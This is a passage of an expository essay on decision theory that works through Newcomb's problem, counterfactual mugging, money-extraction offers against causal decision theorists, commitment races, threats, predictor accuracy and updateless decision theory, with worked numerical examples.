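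*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how an employee used the idea in a real pay negotiation. It recommends publishing a "flight curve", which gives the chance of leaving after each possible outcome, so that the employer can work out how much it could expect to lose by making a poor offer. The employee got an average grade, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

To apply the rule, an agent also has to decide what share is fair. When two strangers divide a windfall of $10, $5 each is the obvious choice. In the used-car deal, the dealer would accept $7,500 and the car is worth $9,000 to the buyer, so splitting the gain equally would give a price of $8,250. But the dealer might argue that $8,400 is fair because strangers pay it. The dealer and the buyer could then both follow Yudkowsky's rule and still sometimes fail to make a deal that would benefit them both.

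### A sale that loses the buyer money

Accepting $4 leaves the responder richer. But in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) devised an offer that a follower of CDT accepts even though it loses them money on average.

A seller has two closed boxes and charges $1 for either. The buyer may buy one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her forecast has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and the buyer has no way to choose at random that she can't predict.

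Whichever box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3. On average it holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses 25 cents. A follower of EDT buys nothing, because choosing a box is evidence that it is empty.

A follower of CDT reasons that he can't affect what the seller did yesterday. He starts from his present beliefs about her forecast. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she expected him to buy neither. Box 1 contains money unless she expected him to buy it, and the same goes for box 2:

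P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

Because p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. The buyer calculates that the box with that probability holds at least $1.50 on average. It costs $1, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents and buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and wishes he had chosen the other.

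The seller makes this offer because she expects him to buy. If she expected him to refuse, she would have to put $3 in both boxes, and she would lose $2 if he bought one after all.

In a second version, the buyer loses money for certain. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes, and he knows that on Tuesday he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average. He treats that purchase as a fact about the world, so he pays the $0.20 to avoid the larger expected loss. He could have kept his money by declining both offers.

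The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens one of the defences of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer examine, that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. Given that he will buy one of the boxes, she would be right half the time by guessing. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He still expects to gain at least 5 cents, and she expects to make 5.5 cents. Many people are at least this predictable. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

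The buyer could try tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. CDT allows this when the two boxes look equally good, but never requires it, so some followers of CDT would still lose money. A seller who can see the buyer toss the coin could also empty both boxes when he does. Tossing the coin would then cause the buyer a loss, so he would go back to choosing a box himself.

A defender might instead say that CDT was never meant for such cases, but this reply is awkward because the sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which philosophers use to show what is distinctive about CDT.

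CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem changes over time because the predictor examines the agent. The payment on Monday can't be explained this way as a harmless change of perspective, since the seller made her forecast on Sunday and nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday.

A defender could also modify CDT so that the buyer follows the policy he would have chosen on Monday. He then won't pay the $0.20, because a policy of buying nothing is better. But the original sale has no earlier decision, so he still buys a box. He would buy neither if he considered several sets of probabilities and judged each purchase by the least favourable, because each box is probably empty under at least one set. He could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

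The sale is a serious problem for ordinary CDT, but it gives little support to the view that agents should choose whole policies. An EDT agent refuses the boxes by evaluating only that act, and would still pay the ransomware gang. The firm can already see that the gang has attacked when it decides whether to pay, whereas the buyer can't see what is in the boxes, so his choice is still evidence about their contents.

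### When both sides commit

So far the gang has adjusted its plans to the firm. It could instead commit itself to attacking firms even if it expects them to refuse, perhaps by releasing a program that it can't call back. Each refusal would cost it $10,000, but some firms that used to refuse might give in once they saw that refusing no longer protected them. If a share f of the firms pays, the gang makes an average of

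f × $100,000 − $10,000

per attack, which is a profit if more than 10 per cent of them pay.

If the gang commits first and the firm finds out, the firm can lose $100,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. If the firm has already made itself unable to pay, the gang's commitment only harms them both. Each side therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows. Either side might also commit to ignoring the other's commitments, and the other could do the same. Predicting each other doesn't solve the problem. If each side waits for a complete simulation of the other before choosing, and each simulation includes the other side's simulation, neither ever finishes.

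Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this situation is dangerous for "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They don't care whether their options are bad because someone behaved maliciously earlier, so other agents can commit to a harsh demand and expect them to make the best of it. Since consequentialists can benefit from doing this to one another, they have a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought carefully about the commitment.

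Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that following UDT doesn't necessarily keep agents out of such races. The earlier beliefs that UDT relies on may favour an aggressive commitment. Soto was responding to people discussing conflicts between superintelligent AI systems, who hoped that UDT agents would avoid these races because they already act on policies and don't need to bind themselves.

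Suppose two agents could split $10 equally, but each can first commit to taking $8 or nothing. An agent that commits gets $8 if the other gives in and nothing if the other has also committed. Committing has a higher expected payoff than a certain $5 if the chance that the other gives in is above 62.5 per cent. If both agents put that chance at 70 per cent, both commit and both get nothing. Both applied UDT correctly, but their beliefs about each other were wrong.

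An agent could learn more about the other side before deciding. That would help it avoid a clash, but Soto points out that if the other side knows the agent will give in on discovering a commitment, it has a reason to commit. Even thinking about what the other side is likely to do can have this effect, so an agent may want to commit before it has thought much. Learning everything and then choosing which facts to ignore doesn't solve the problem, because if that choice depends on what the agent has learned, the other side can take advantage of that too.

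Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. In a separate discussion of commitment races, he argued that they happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Under his rule for unfair offers, if one agent demands $8 out of $10, the other accepts with a probability just under 5/8, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because the other agent responds the same way.

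Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn safely in this sense, but he worries that they still have to decide in advance how their actions will depend on what they learn. Agents with different beliefs or ideas of fairness may choose policies that clash, and he knows of no convincing argument that they will all choose compatible ones. He also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because it helps agents find ways to take a larger share as well as ways to cooperate. Similarly, beating a copy of yourself at the board game Go doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too.

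Yudkowsky's rule removes the profit from an aggressive commitment, but it discourages one only if the other side expects the rule before committing. An agent that has already bound itself to demand $8, because it wrongly believed that everyone gives in, can't take the demand back. If the responder follows the rule, a little over three in eight such meetings end with nothing for either side. The responder can therefore still suffer from other agents' mistakes, even though nobody profits by exploiting it.

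*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that commitment races are easy to avoid because an artificial superintelligence could resist influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. The author then found a "potentially fatal flaw" in that argument, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

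### Threats and hard bargains

A policy of refusing threats is of little use to an agent that can't tell which demands are threats. One test is whether the other side would carry out the act even if it couldn't change anyone's behaviour. Stormy would gain nothing by revealing Donald's secret if he had no money, so her demand is a threat. A journalist who intends to publish the secret even if he can't pay isn't threatening him. If he pays her to drop the story, he is buying a story she would otherwise have published.

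But this test also counts a lot of ordinary bargaining as threats. A responder who rejects $4 gives up that money to make the proposer lose $6, which he has no reason to do unless it affects what people offer him. A dealer who would accept $7,500 for a car but walks away from $8,000 is doing much the same.

Another test compares the result of refusing with what would have happened if the two sides had never met. A firm that refuses the gang ends up $1,000,000 worse off than if the gang had never existed. A responder who rejects an offer ends up with nothing, as he would have without the proposer. The test explains why ransomware seems different from a stingy offer, but it can be too lenient. Someone might own the only device that can save a civilisation and refuse to sell it for less than 99.9 per cent of everything the civilisation has. By this test the owner is only driving a hard bargain,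 because a civilisation that refused the deal would die, just as it would have if the owner had never existed.

In the online discussion *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, one contributor compares a demand with what the person making it ought to do. On this view, someone who wants a divorce and would go through with it may accept money to stay married, but someone who sells food to a family so poor that he ought to give it away is guilty of extortion. This standard fits ordinary moral judgements better, but it requires an agreed view of what people owe one another. Two sides who disagree about that may each believe the other is making the threat.

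An agent choosing a policy needs to know what the other side would do if it expected the agent to refuse. The agent often doesn't need to decide whether the proposal counts as a threat. The ransomware gang would look for another victim, so refusing saves the firm the whole ransom. A greedy proposer would make a better offer. A seller with a better buyer waiting would sell to that buyer, so refusing would lose the agent a deal it wanted.

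The traveller in the desert may not know which response to expect. If he resolves to pay at most $700 of the $1,000, he saves $300 if the trip costs the driver only $600. If it costs her $900, she leaves him behind, and he loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. This policy is therefore bad if the chance that the trip costs her $900 is above roughly 1 in 3,300.

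## How accurate must the predictor be?

A driver who misjudges one traveller in ten will sometimes rescue a man who then refuses to pay, and sometimes leave behind one who would have paid. A traveller who would pay is still more likely to be rescued, but he has to weigh that advantage against the fee. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right about the agent, and assume for now that p is the same for every policy. In each of the standard cases, the policy-based answer does better on average when p is above a certain value, as judged before the predictor makes its forecast.

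In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer gets the million when the predictor is right. A two-boxer gets it when the predictor is wrong, and gets the $1,000 either way:

Value of one-boxing = p × $1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth more when (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000, so p must be above 0.5005. The philosopher William MacAskill remarks in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor only has to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem. If the predictor is less accurate, the closed box must offer more for one-boxing to be worth it. At 55 per cent accuracy, it must offer more than ten times as much as the open box.

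In counterfactual mugging, an imperfect Omega fails to reward some payers on heads and rewards some refusers by mistake:

Value of paying on tails = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × p × $10,000

Value of refusing on tails = 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000

Paying is worth more if (2p − 1) × $10,000 is greater than $100, so p must be above 0.505.

For the traveller, let L be the value of his life and F the driver's fee. He can only pay the fee if she rescues him:

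Value of paying = p × (L − F)

Value of refusing = (1 − p) × L

Paying is worth more than not paying if the driver's accuracy, p, is above L / (2L − F), where L is the value of the life and F is the fee. With a life worth $1,000,000 and a fee of $1,000, that threshold is about 0.50025. If the fee were $500,000, the driver would have to be right more than two times in three for paying to be worth more.

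In blackmail, let H be the harm the victim suffers if he refuses and D the blackmailer's demand. The blackmailer threatens payers when he is right about them and refusers when he is wrong:

Expected loss from paying = p × D

Expected loss from refusing = (1 − p) × H

Refusing loses less if p is above H / (H + D).

| Case | Policy | Does better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | 0.5005 |
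| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on tails | 0.505 |
| Hitchhiker, life $1,000,000, fee $1,000 | Pay in town | 0.50025 |
| Blackmail, harm $1,000, demand $100 | Refuse | 0.91 |
| Blackmail, harm $1,000,000, demand $1 | Refuse | 0.999999 |

These thresholds are for comparing policies in advance. When actually facing the choice, an agent that follows CDT ignores all of them, and one that follows EDT uses only the threshold for Newcomb's problem.

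### Why blackmail needs a better predictor

In the first three cases, the forecast determines whether the agent gets something large, and the policy requires giving up something small. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 1 − p to p. Even at 51 per cent accuracy, the chance of getting $1,000,000 rises by 2 percentage points. That increase is worth $20,000 on average, while one-boxing costs $1,000.

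When a blackmailer threatens harm much larger than his demand, refusing to pay is worthwhile only if he predicts very accurately. A policy of refusing makes a threat less likely, but each threat avoided saves only the demand, while each threat that still arrives brings the full harm. Suppose the harm is $1,000, the demand is $100, and the blackmailer correctly predicts whether the victim would pay 90 per cent of the time. Refusing lowers the chance of a threat from 90 to 10 per cent, which saves $80 on average. But in the remaining 10 per cent of cases the victim loses $900 more than he would by paying, an average of $90, so refusing is slightly worse than paying. If the demand is $1 and the harm is $1,000,000, refusing saves at most $1, while even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistaken threat loses the victim about $10 on average.

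A single number for accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the blackmailer makes. Suppose he threatens a payer with probability t and a refuser with probability e. Refusing is better if the expected harm to a refuser, e × H, is less than the expected payment by a payer, t × D. If the harm is ten times the demand and he threatens one payer in five, refusing is better only if he threatens fewer than one refuser in fifty.

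A blackmailer who predicts well may still threaten many refusers, because he cares about profit rather than accuracy. The ransomware gang, for example, breaks even on a firm with a 10 per cent chance of paying, so it will attack some firms that it expects to refuse. To deter the gang, a firm with a policy of refusing must therefore make it at least 90 per cent sure that the firm won't pay, and surer still if attacks cost less.

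### What the forecast depends on

High accuracy alone does not justify one-boxing. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. Suppose 100 Scots and 100 English people play, and 90 per cent of each group follow their national tendency. The predictor fills the box for every Scot and nobody else, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. One-boxers get $900,000 on average and two-boxers get $101,000.

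But every Scot finds a full box, including the ten who take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Every English player finds an empty one, including the ten who take only that box. Within each nation, the two-boxers get $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The formula for Newcomb's problem gives the wrong answer here because it assumes that an agent with a different policy would have had a different chance of getting the million. That is true when the predictor simulates the agent, but when it checks passports, a Scot has the same chance whatever she decides.

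An agent can sometimes tell the two predictors apart by looking at their mistakes. If all the people who took both boxes and still got the million were Scots, the predictor is probably basing its predictions on nationality. A simulator that occasionally malfunctions would make mistakes about people of both nationalities.

A predictor that tests for a gene works like one that checks passports, except that people usually don't know whether they have the gene. Topper gives a similar example, in which a gene makes people more likely both to enjoy coffee and to develop cancer, and giving up coffee doesn't remove the gene.

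The used-car buyer's record could come from a policy of never raising her first offer, or from a policy of never raising it until her last car. If dealers know only her record, both policies get her the same low prices for twenty years, and the second also gains her $600 on the last deal. So even on the policy-based view, she should pay her last dealer the $8,400, unless dealers can read her character well enough to predict the exception.

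MacAskill thinks such cases are a serious problem for FDT. A predictor could base her prediction on the agent's nationality or past behaviour, or could paint the open box green because she knows the agent struggles to resist green things. None of these methods involves running anything like the agent's decision process. He concludes that a follower of FDT would take both boxes in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

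That depends on why someone favours one-boxing. Someone who favours it only because one-boxers tend to end up rich has the same reason to one-box with the passport-checker, where one-boxers average $900,000. But if the reason is that a different decision would have changed the forecast, it doesn't apply to the passport-checker, and the consistent choice there is to take both boxes.

### Should a small change in the predictor change the answer?

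If the right choice depends on how the predictor works, the choice must change at some point, and MacAskill objects that FDT puts this point somewhere arbitrary. Suppose a brain lesion makes people take one box and also causes the money to be there, through a physical mechanism without any agent's involvement. A follower of FDT regards this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Then suppose instead that someone examines the lesion, sees that it will make the person take one box, and fills the box for that reason. This looks like a prediction, so the follower of FDT would presumably take one box. MacAskill asks why it should matter so much that the lesion's influence passes through another agent.

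He also asks about cases in between, such as a box-filler who only partly understands what he is doing. Or we could start with a simple physical process and gradually make it more like a mind making predictions. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

The best choice often switches abruptly as a probability changes gradually, so a sudden change of advice isn't a fault in itself. Someone may leave their umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 29 per cent and take it when the chance is 31 per cent. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks there is a probability r that the forecast perfectly tracks its decision, and that otherwise the forecast would be the same whatever it decided. One-boxing then gains r × $1,000,000 on average and costs $1,000, so the best choice changes when r is 0.001. The two choices are equally good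 at that point, so an agent that makes the wrong choice when r is close to 0.001 loses almost nothing on average.

This reply succeeds when the agent is unsure how the predictor works, but it is less convincing if the agent knows every physical detail of each case in MacAskill's series. A defender of FDT must then say whether each process computes the agent's decision function. If the answer must be either yes or no, one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $999,000 better between two almost identical cases. The defender could avoid this by allowing the forecast to depend on the decision to some degree, but would need to explain how to measure that dependence. MacAskill points out that Yudkowsky and Soares describe the account of counterfactuals behind FDT as an open problem.

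### Newcomb's Revenge

Even a predictor that reads the agent's decision process perfectly may not reward one-boxers. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The agent faces an open box with $1,000 and a closed box, and a demon has tried to work out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon puts $1 million in the closed box if the agent would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if the agent would take only the closed box.

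Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge game, because the demon predicts what they would do in the original game. Those who would take one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000. A one-boxer can't get the larger amount by adopting the policy "take one box in the original and both in the Revenge", because the demon punishes that policy.

Schwarz uses the case to argue against the claim that one-boxers do better in general. If an agent is equally likely to face either game, and both predictors are perfect, agents disposed to one-box in the original game get $500,500 on average, and those disposed to two-box in it get $501,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think one game is more likely than the other. He also rejects the complaint that the Revenge is unfair, because the original predictor rewards one disposition just as the demon rewards the other.

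A reader of Schwarz's essay replied that Newcomb's problem resembles everyday life much more closely, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, and they rarely reward those who would betray trust. According to another comment, real people also care about integrity, fairness and their reputation, so fewer everyday situations are Newcomb problems than you would think if you counted only money. If the first reader is right, a disposition to one-box is still worth having, but only because of the predictors people actually meet, and an agent who expected mostly demons should want to be a two-boxer.

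### How readable are people?

The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested in 1993 whether strangers could predict each other's choices after talking for 30 minutes. The 99 participants talked in groups of three, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperated got $2 each, and two who defected got $1 each. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. The players could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promises. Each player then predicted what the other two would do. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to hide it.

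Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) reported three similar studies in *We can see inside*. The first, with 60 participants, found no sign that people could predict each other, but the other two, with 84 and 158, found evidence that they could. The researchers combined their results with those of Frank's team and two other groups, and found that the odds of a player predicting cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner did cooperate as when the partner defected (odds ratio 2.187, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.341 to 3.568).

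If players recognised cooperators and defectors with equal accuracy p, the odds ratio would equal (p / (1 − p))². An odds ratio of 2.187 would then give a p of about 0.60, with a confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.65. These figures are rough, because the players expected cooperation too often. The analysis also left out people who openly said they would defect, whose partners always predicted them correctly.

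An accuracy of 0.60 is easily enough to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A driver who predicts this accurately would also give the traveller a reason to be someone who pays, as long as her fee was less than a third of the value he put on his life. But 0.60 is far below the 0.91 needed to justify refusing a $100 demand backed by a $1,000 harm. A blackmailer may study his victim for longer than half an hour, and so might predict more accurately.

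People also seem harder to read when they don't know a game is coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), Manson, Gervais and Kline had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. The students could not predict each other's choices better than chance. Some people who watched the conversations on video did slightly better, but their predictions were reliable only for students of the opposite sex.

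The two results may differ because the tasks did. In the experiment by Frank's team, players could talk about the game and judge whether a promise sounded honest. Manson and colleagues regard this as detecting liars rather than defectors. The driver in the desert has a similar task, since she hears the traveller promise to pay. Her task is easier than that of a dealer who has only chatted with a buyer about the weather.

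Manson and colleagues also found that students from wealthier neighbourhoods were more likely to cooperate. A predictor who knew where each student grew up might therefore beat chance without knowing anything about how they reasoned. Players in the other experiments may have done something similar, since we can't tell from their accuracy whether they were reading each other's intentions or using cues like nationality.

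### Translucent players

Standard game theory assumes that players are opaque, so if one player changes plans, the others carry on as before. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies players who believe that others may notice the change and respond to it. In one example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. A firm gains a small reward if it sues and suffers a large penalty if it is sued. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak.

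Suppose a firm would gain $10,000 by suing another firm and lose $1,000,000 if the other firm sued it. If it expects the other firm to sue only after learning of its plan, suing has a lower expected value than not suing whenever the chance of a leak is above 1 per cent. Both firms can therefore do better if they are slightly translucent, meaning that their plans might leak, than if they keep perfect secrets.

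Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to experiments in which people cooperate with strangers. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and defect too. Her expected payoffs are:

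Value of cooperating = β × b − c

Value of defecting = (1 − α) × β × b

Cooperating is better if αβb is greater than c. This fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit (b) is larger and less when the cost (c) is higher, though other theories predict that too.

Players in a laboratory often make their choices on separate computers, where nobody can notice a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern suggest that players apply beliefs from everyday life, where other people often can notice such a change. They cite research by Gilovich and others that found liars overestimate how easily people can detect their lies.

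Translucency probably doesn't fully explain why people cooperate. In the game that Manson and colleagues used, cooperating cost a student $3 and gave the other student $6, and students cooperated 66 per cent of the time. For translucency alone to make cooperating worthwhile, a student who correctly expected that rate would have to think the other had about a 76 per cent chance of noticing a switch to defecting.

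Overestimating how predictable one is can be expensive. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and threatens $1,000 of harm. The victim believes that the blackmailer can predict whether he will pay with 95 per cent accuracy, but the true figure is 60 per cent. He expects to lose an average of $50 by refusing and $95 by paying, so he adopts a policy of refusing. At the true accuracy, refusing costs him $400 on average, while paying would have cost $60.

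A translucent player can justify cooperating without the policy-based view. If changing her plan may cause the other player to retaliate, a follower of CDT counts that as an ordinary consequence. During the drive, the traveller has the same kind of reason to keep his intention to pay, because the driver might notice a change of mind and turn back, but he no longer has that reason once they reach town.

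## Why should a policy bind you if you never chose it?

An agent that can bind itself in advance avoids most of these difficulties. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives figures for Newcomb's problem with glass boxes. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes when they see the million, so a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time usually leaves them an empty box, and they average $11,000. If they could, followers of both theories would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 behind whenever they saw the million, and they would then average $990,010. In counterfactual mugging, too, followers of both theories would have seen the value of agreeing to pay Omega if asked beforehand, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*.

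Hardly anyone disputes that an agent would be wise to bind itself to paying if it had the chance. But Omega's agent never had that chance, so a defender of paying has to explain why the agent should act as if it had bound itself.

### The rule of updateless decision theory

Nesov published counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the first version of UDT to 13 August that year, when the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong.

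Dai treats the agent as a program, S, that takes in everything the agent remembers and senses and outputs a decision. The world is a larger program that may run S in several places, such as the agent's head and a predictor's simulation. To judge a possible output, the agent works out how the larger program would run if S gave that output wherever it received the same input. It then chooses the output with the best average result.

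The agent never deletes the possibilities that its input has ruled out. In Omega's game, the larger program has a branch for each side of the coin. On tails, it runs S and subtracts $100 if S pays. On heads, it runs Omega's forecast of S and adds $10,000 if the forecast predicts that S would pay on tails. An agent that has seen tails still gives each branch a weight of 0.5, so it pays.

In February 2010 Dai found a fault in this version. Suppose Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other, and they get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. If copy 1 assumes copy 2 will choose as it does, A and B both seem to earn nothing. If it assumes copy 2 will do the opposite, A and B both seem to earn $10. Under either assumption the options look equally good, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons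 the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets any money.

Dai fixed the problem by having the agent choose a whole table of inputs and outputs before looking at its own input. One of the best tables is "A if your number is 1, B if it is 2". Both copies settle on the same table, look up their own numbers and collect $10 each.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the repaired rule as a formula. For each policy f, the agent calculates

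EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world and U(E) is its value to the agent. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent's policy is f, according to the agent's *prior*, its beliefs before it observed anything. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest EU and, when it receives an observation X, performs the act f*(X). X does not appear in the formula for EU, so the agent uses it only to look up which act f* prescribes.

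An agent that follows this rule still learns from what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores better for being more accurate. The best policy is to say 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball is red, because four of the remaining nine balls are red. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would say the same. A policy can respond to any observation, as long as the agent judges all the responses together by its prior.

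### How an observation reverses the choice

The following tree shows where UDT and ordinary updating part in Omega's game:

```
coin
 ├── heads (0.5)
 │     ├── Omega forecasts payment on tails:   +$10,000
 │     └── Omega forecasts refusal on tails:         $0
 └── tails (0.5)
       ├── agent pays:                            −$100
       └── agent refuses:                            $0
```

If Omega forecasts perfectly, the agent's policy determines which line is reached on both branches. Let q be the probability of tails. A policy of paying is then better than a policy of refusing by

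(1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100

When q, the probability of tails, is 0.5, paying is better than refusing by $4,950 on average. An agent that sees tails and updates changes only q, setting it to 1. This removes the heads branch from the tree, so paying is now worse by $100.

The agent should reverse its choice only if an observation raises q above about 99 per cent. Suppose that before Omega makes its forecast, the agent hears a rumour that the coin has landed tails and raises q to 95 per cent. Committing to pay is worth $500 − $95 = $405, so the agent should commit if it still can.

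Most changes of mind after an observation are harmless. A shopper sets out for the grocer's, hears that it is closed and goes home. If you had asked her that morning what she would do if it were closed, she would have said she would go home. An agent that refuses Omega, however, does the opposite of what it would have wanted beforehand to do in that situation. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

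Like UDT, a causal theory proposed by Barnett avoids it by ignoring the observation. In this theory, from the philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, the agent chooses a policy and counts the policy's effects on predictors and simulations. Barnett admits that ignoring one's own observations is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable assurances.

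### The missing commitment

Chris Leong, a contributor to LessWrong, leans towards paying Omega but thinks the usual reason for paying is bad. He agrees that he would have committed to paying if he had known about the deal in advance. But he didn't know and didn't commit, so anyone who wants him to act as though he had committed must explain why he should.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to one-boxing usually finds the million, which shows that it was in effect committed all along. Leong argues that the reverse happens with Omega's coin flip, where an agent that has seen tails would like to be uncommitted. If it keeps its $100, it learns that it was uncommitted and so broke no commitment, because a committed agent would have paid.

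Leong accepts that a payer would have received $10,000 on heads, but says this stopped being relevant when the coin landed tails, so repeating it doesn't answer him. He also suggests a case with higher stakes. Suppose Omega wants to cut off your hand on tails, and would have saved your life on heads if you were someone who would give up the hand on tails. Before the toss, this might be an excellent bargain. After the coin lands tails, you would be giving up a hand because of an agreement you never made.

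Leong's argument applies less strongly to a traveller whose driver never makes mistakes. He can't find out in town that he was uncommitted, because an uncommitted traveller would still be in the desert. But if the driver misjudges one traveller in a hundred, a traveller who refuses to pay her in town learns that he was one of her mistakes. He is alive and has $1,000 more than an honest traveller. Anyone who accepts Leong's argument about Omega therefore needs some other reason to pay an imperfect driver.

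Nesov had already answered a similar point in an online discussion about a baron who blackmails a countess. Some participants thought that whoever committed first would win. Nesov replied that there is no "first" in precommitment, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in each situation. The agent can discover this about itself or tell others about it. He thought it made only a superficial difference whether the agent had ever made an explicit decision.

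Suppose one agent wrote "I will pay Omega" in its diary last Sunday, and another has never heard of Omega but would pay if asked. Omega predicts that both would pay. A third agent wrote the same entry but would ignore it if the coin landed tails, so Omega predicts that it would refuse. The diary entry therefore matters only if it affects what the agent would do.

Another participant objected that agents do change. Someone unwilling to carry out a plan at ten o'clock might change his mind at half past ten and be ready to carry it out at eleven. Nesov agreed that such an agent runs a different procedure at eleven than at ten, but said that what it does at each time is still a fixed fact. A predictor that examines the agent at ten to forecast what it will do at eleven must therefore forecast the change of mind as well.

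Nesov's reply shows that an agent cannot justify refusing just because it never promised to pay, but it gives the agent no positive reason to pay. Leong can accept that the agent's disposition already settled what it would do, and add that a disposition to refuse leaves it $100 richer in the only situation it will ever face. Nesov can answer that, before the toss, the expected value of that disposition was $4,950 lower than that of a disposition to pay. They can accept each other's figures and still disagree about which one the agent should use when it decides.

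### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit answers that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In an example he takes from Schelling, an armed robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. The man was rational to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

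The philosopher Richard Chappell has written on whether it is always rational to act on a disposition it was rational to acquire. He defends this view with another story based on Parfit's. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever they cost him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Joe later takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and Tom, who can see the change, leaves him alone. One day a mental glitch makes Tom threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die.

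Chappell thinks the pill was a good idea but that Joe's last choice was still disastrously foolish. He draws the same distinction in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer may envy a one-boxer's disposition, which brought the one-boxer a million dollars, without envying the choice to leave $1,000 behind.

Even whether the pill was a good idea depends on how often Tom has glitches. Suppose that shining the shoes costs Joe $10 in time and annoyance, that without the pill Tom would demand it 50 times a year, and that Joe values his life at $1,000,000. The pill saves him $500 a year, so it is worth taking only if the yearly chance of a fatal glitch is below 1 in 2,000. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the pill is worth taking. But if the glitch happens anyway, Joe's disposition stops him from doing a $10 job that would save his life.

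Some of Chappell's readers replied that Joe had acquired the wrong disposition and should have become someone who ignores threats except when they plainly result from an accident. That disposition would be better if Joe could acquire it and Tom couldn't fake an accident. If Tom can fake one, he can use the exception to keep getting his shoes shined.

Another reply is that acts come only from dispositions, so Joe could not have kept the protection and also made an exception on the last day. Chappell can accept this. A patient may be right to take a medicine that he knows will make him sick, even though being sick is bad for him.

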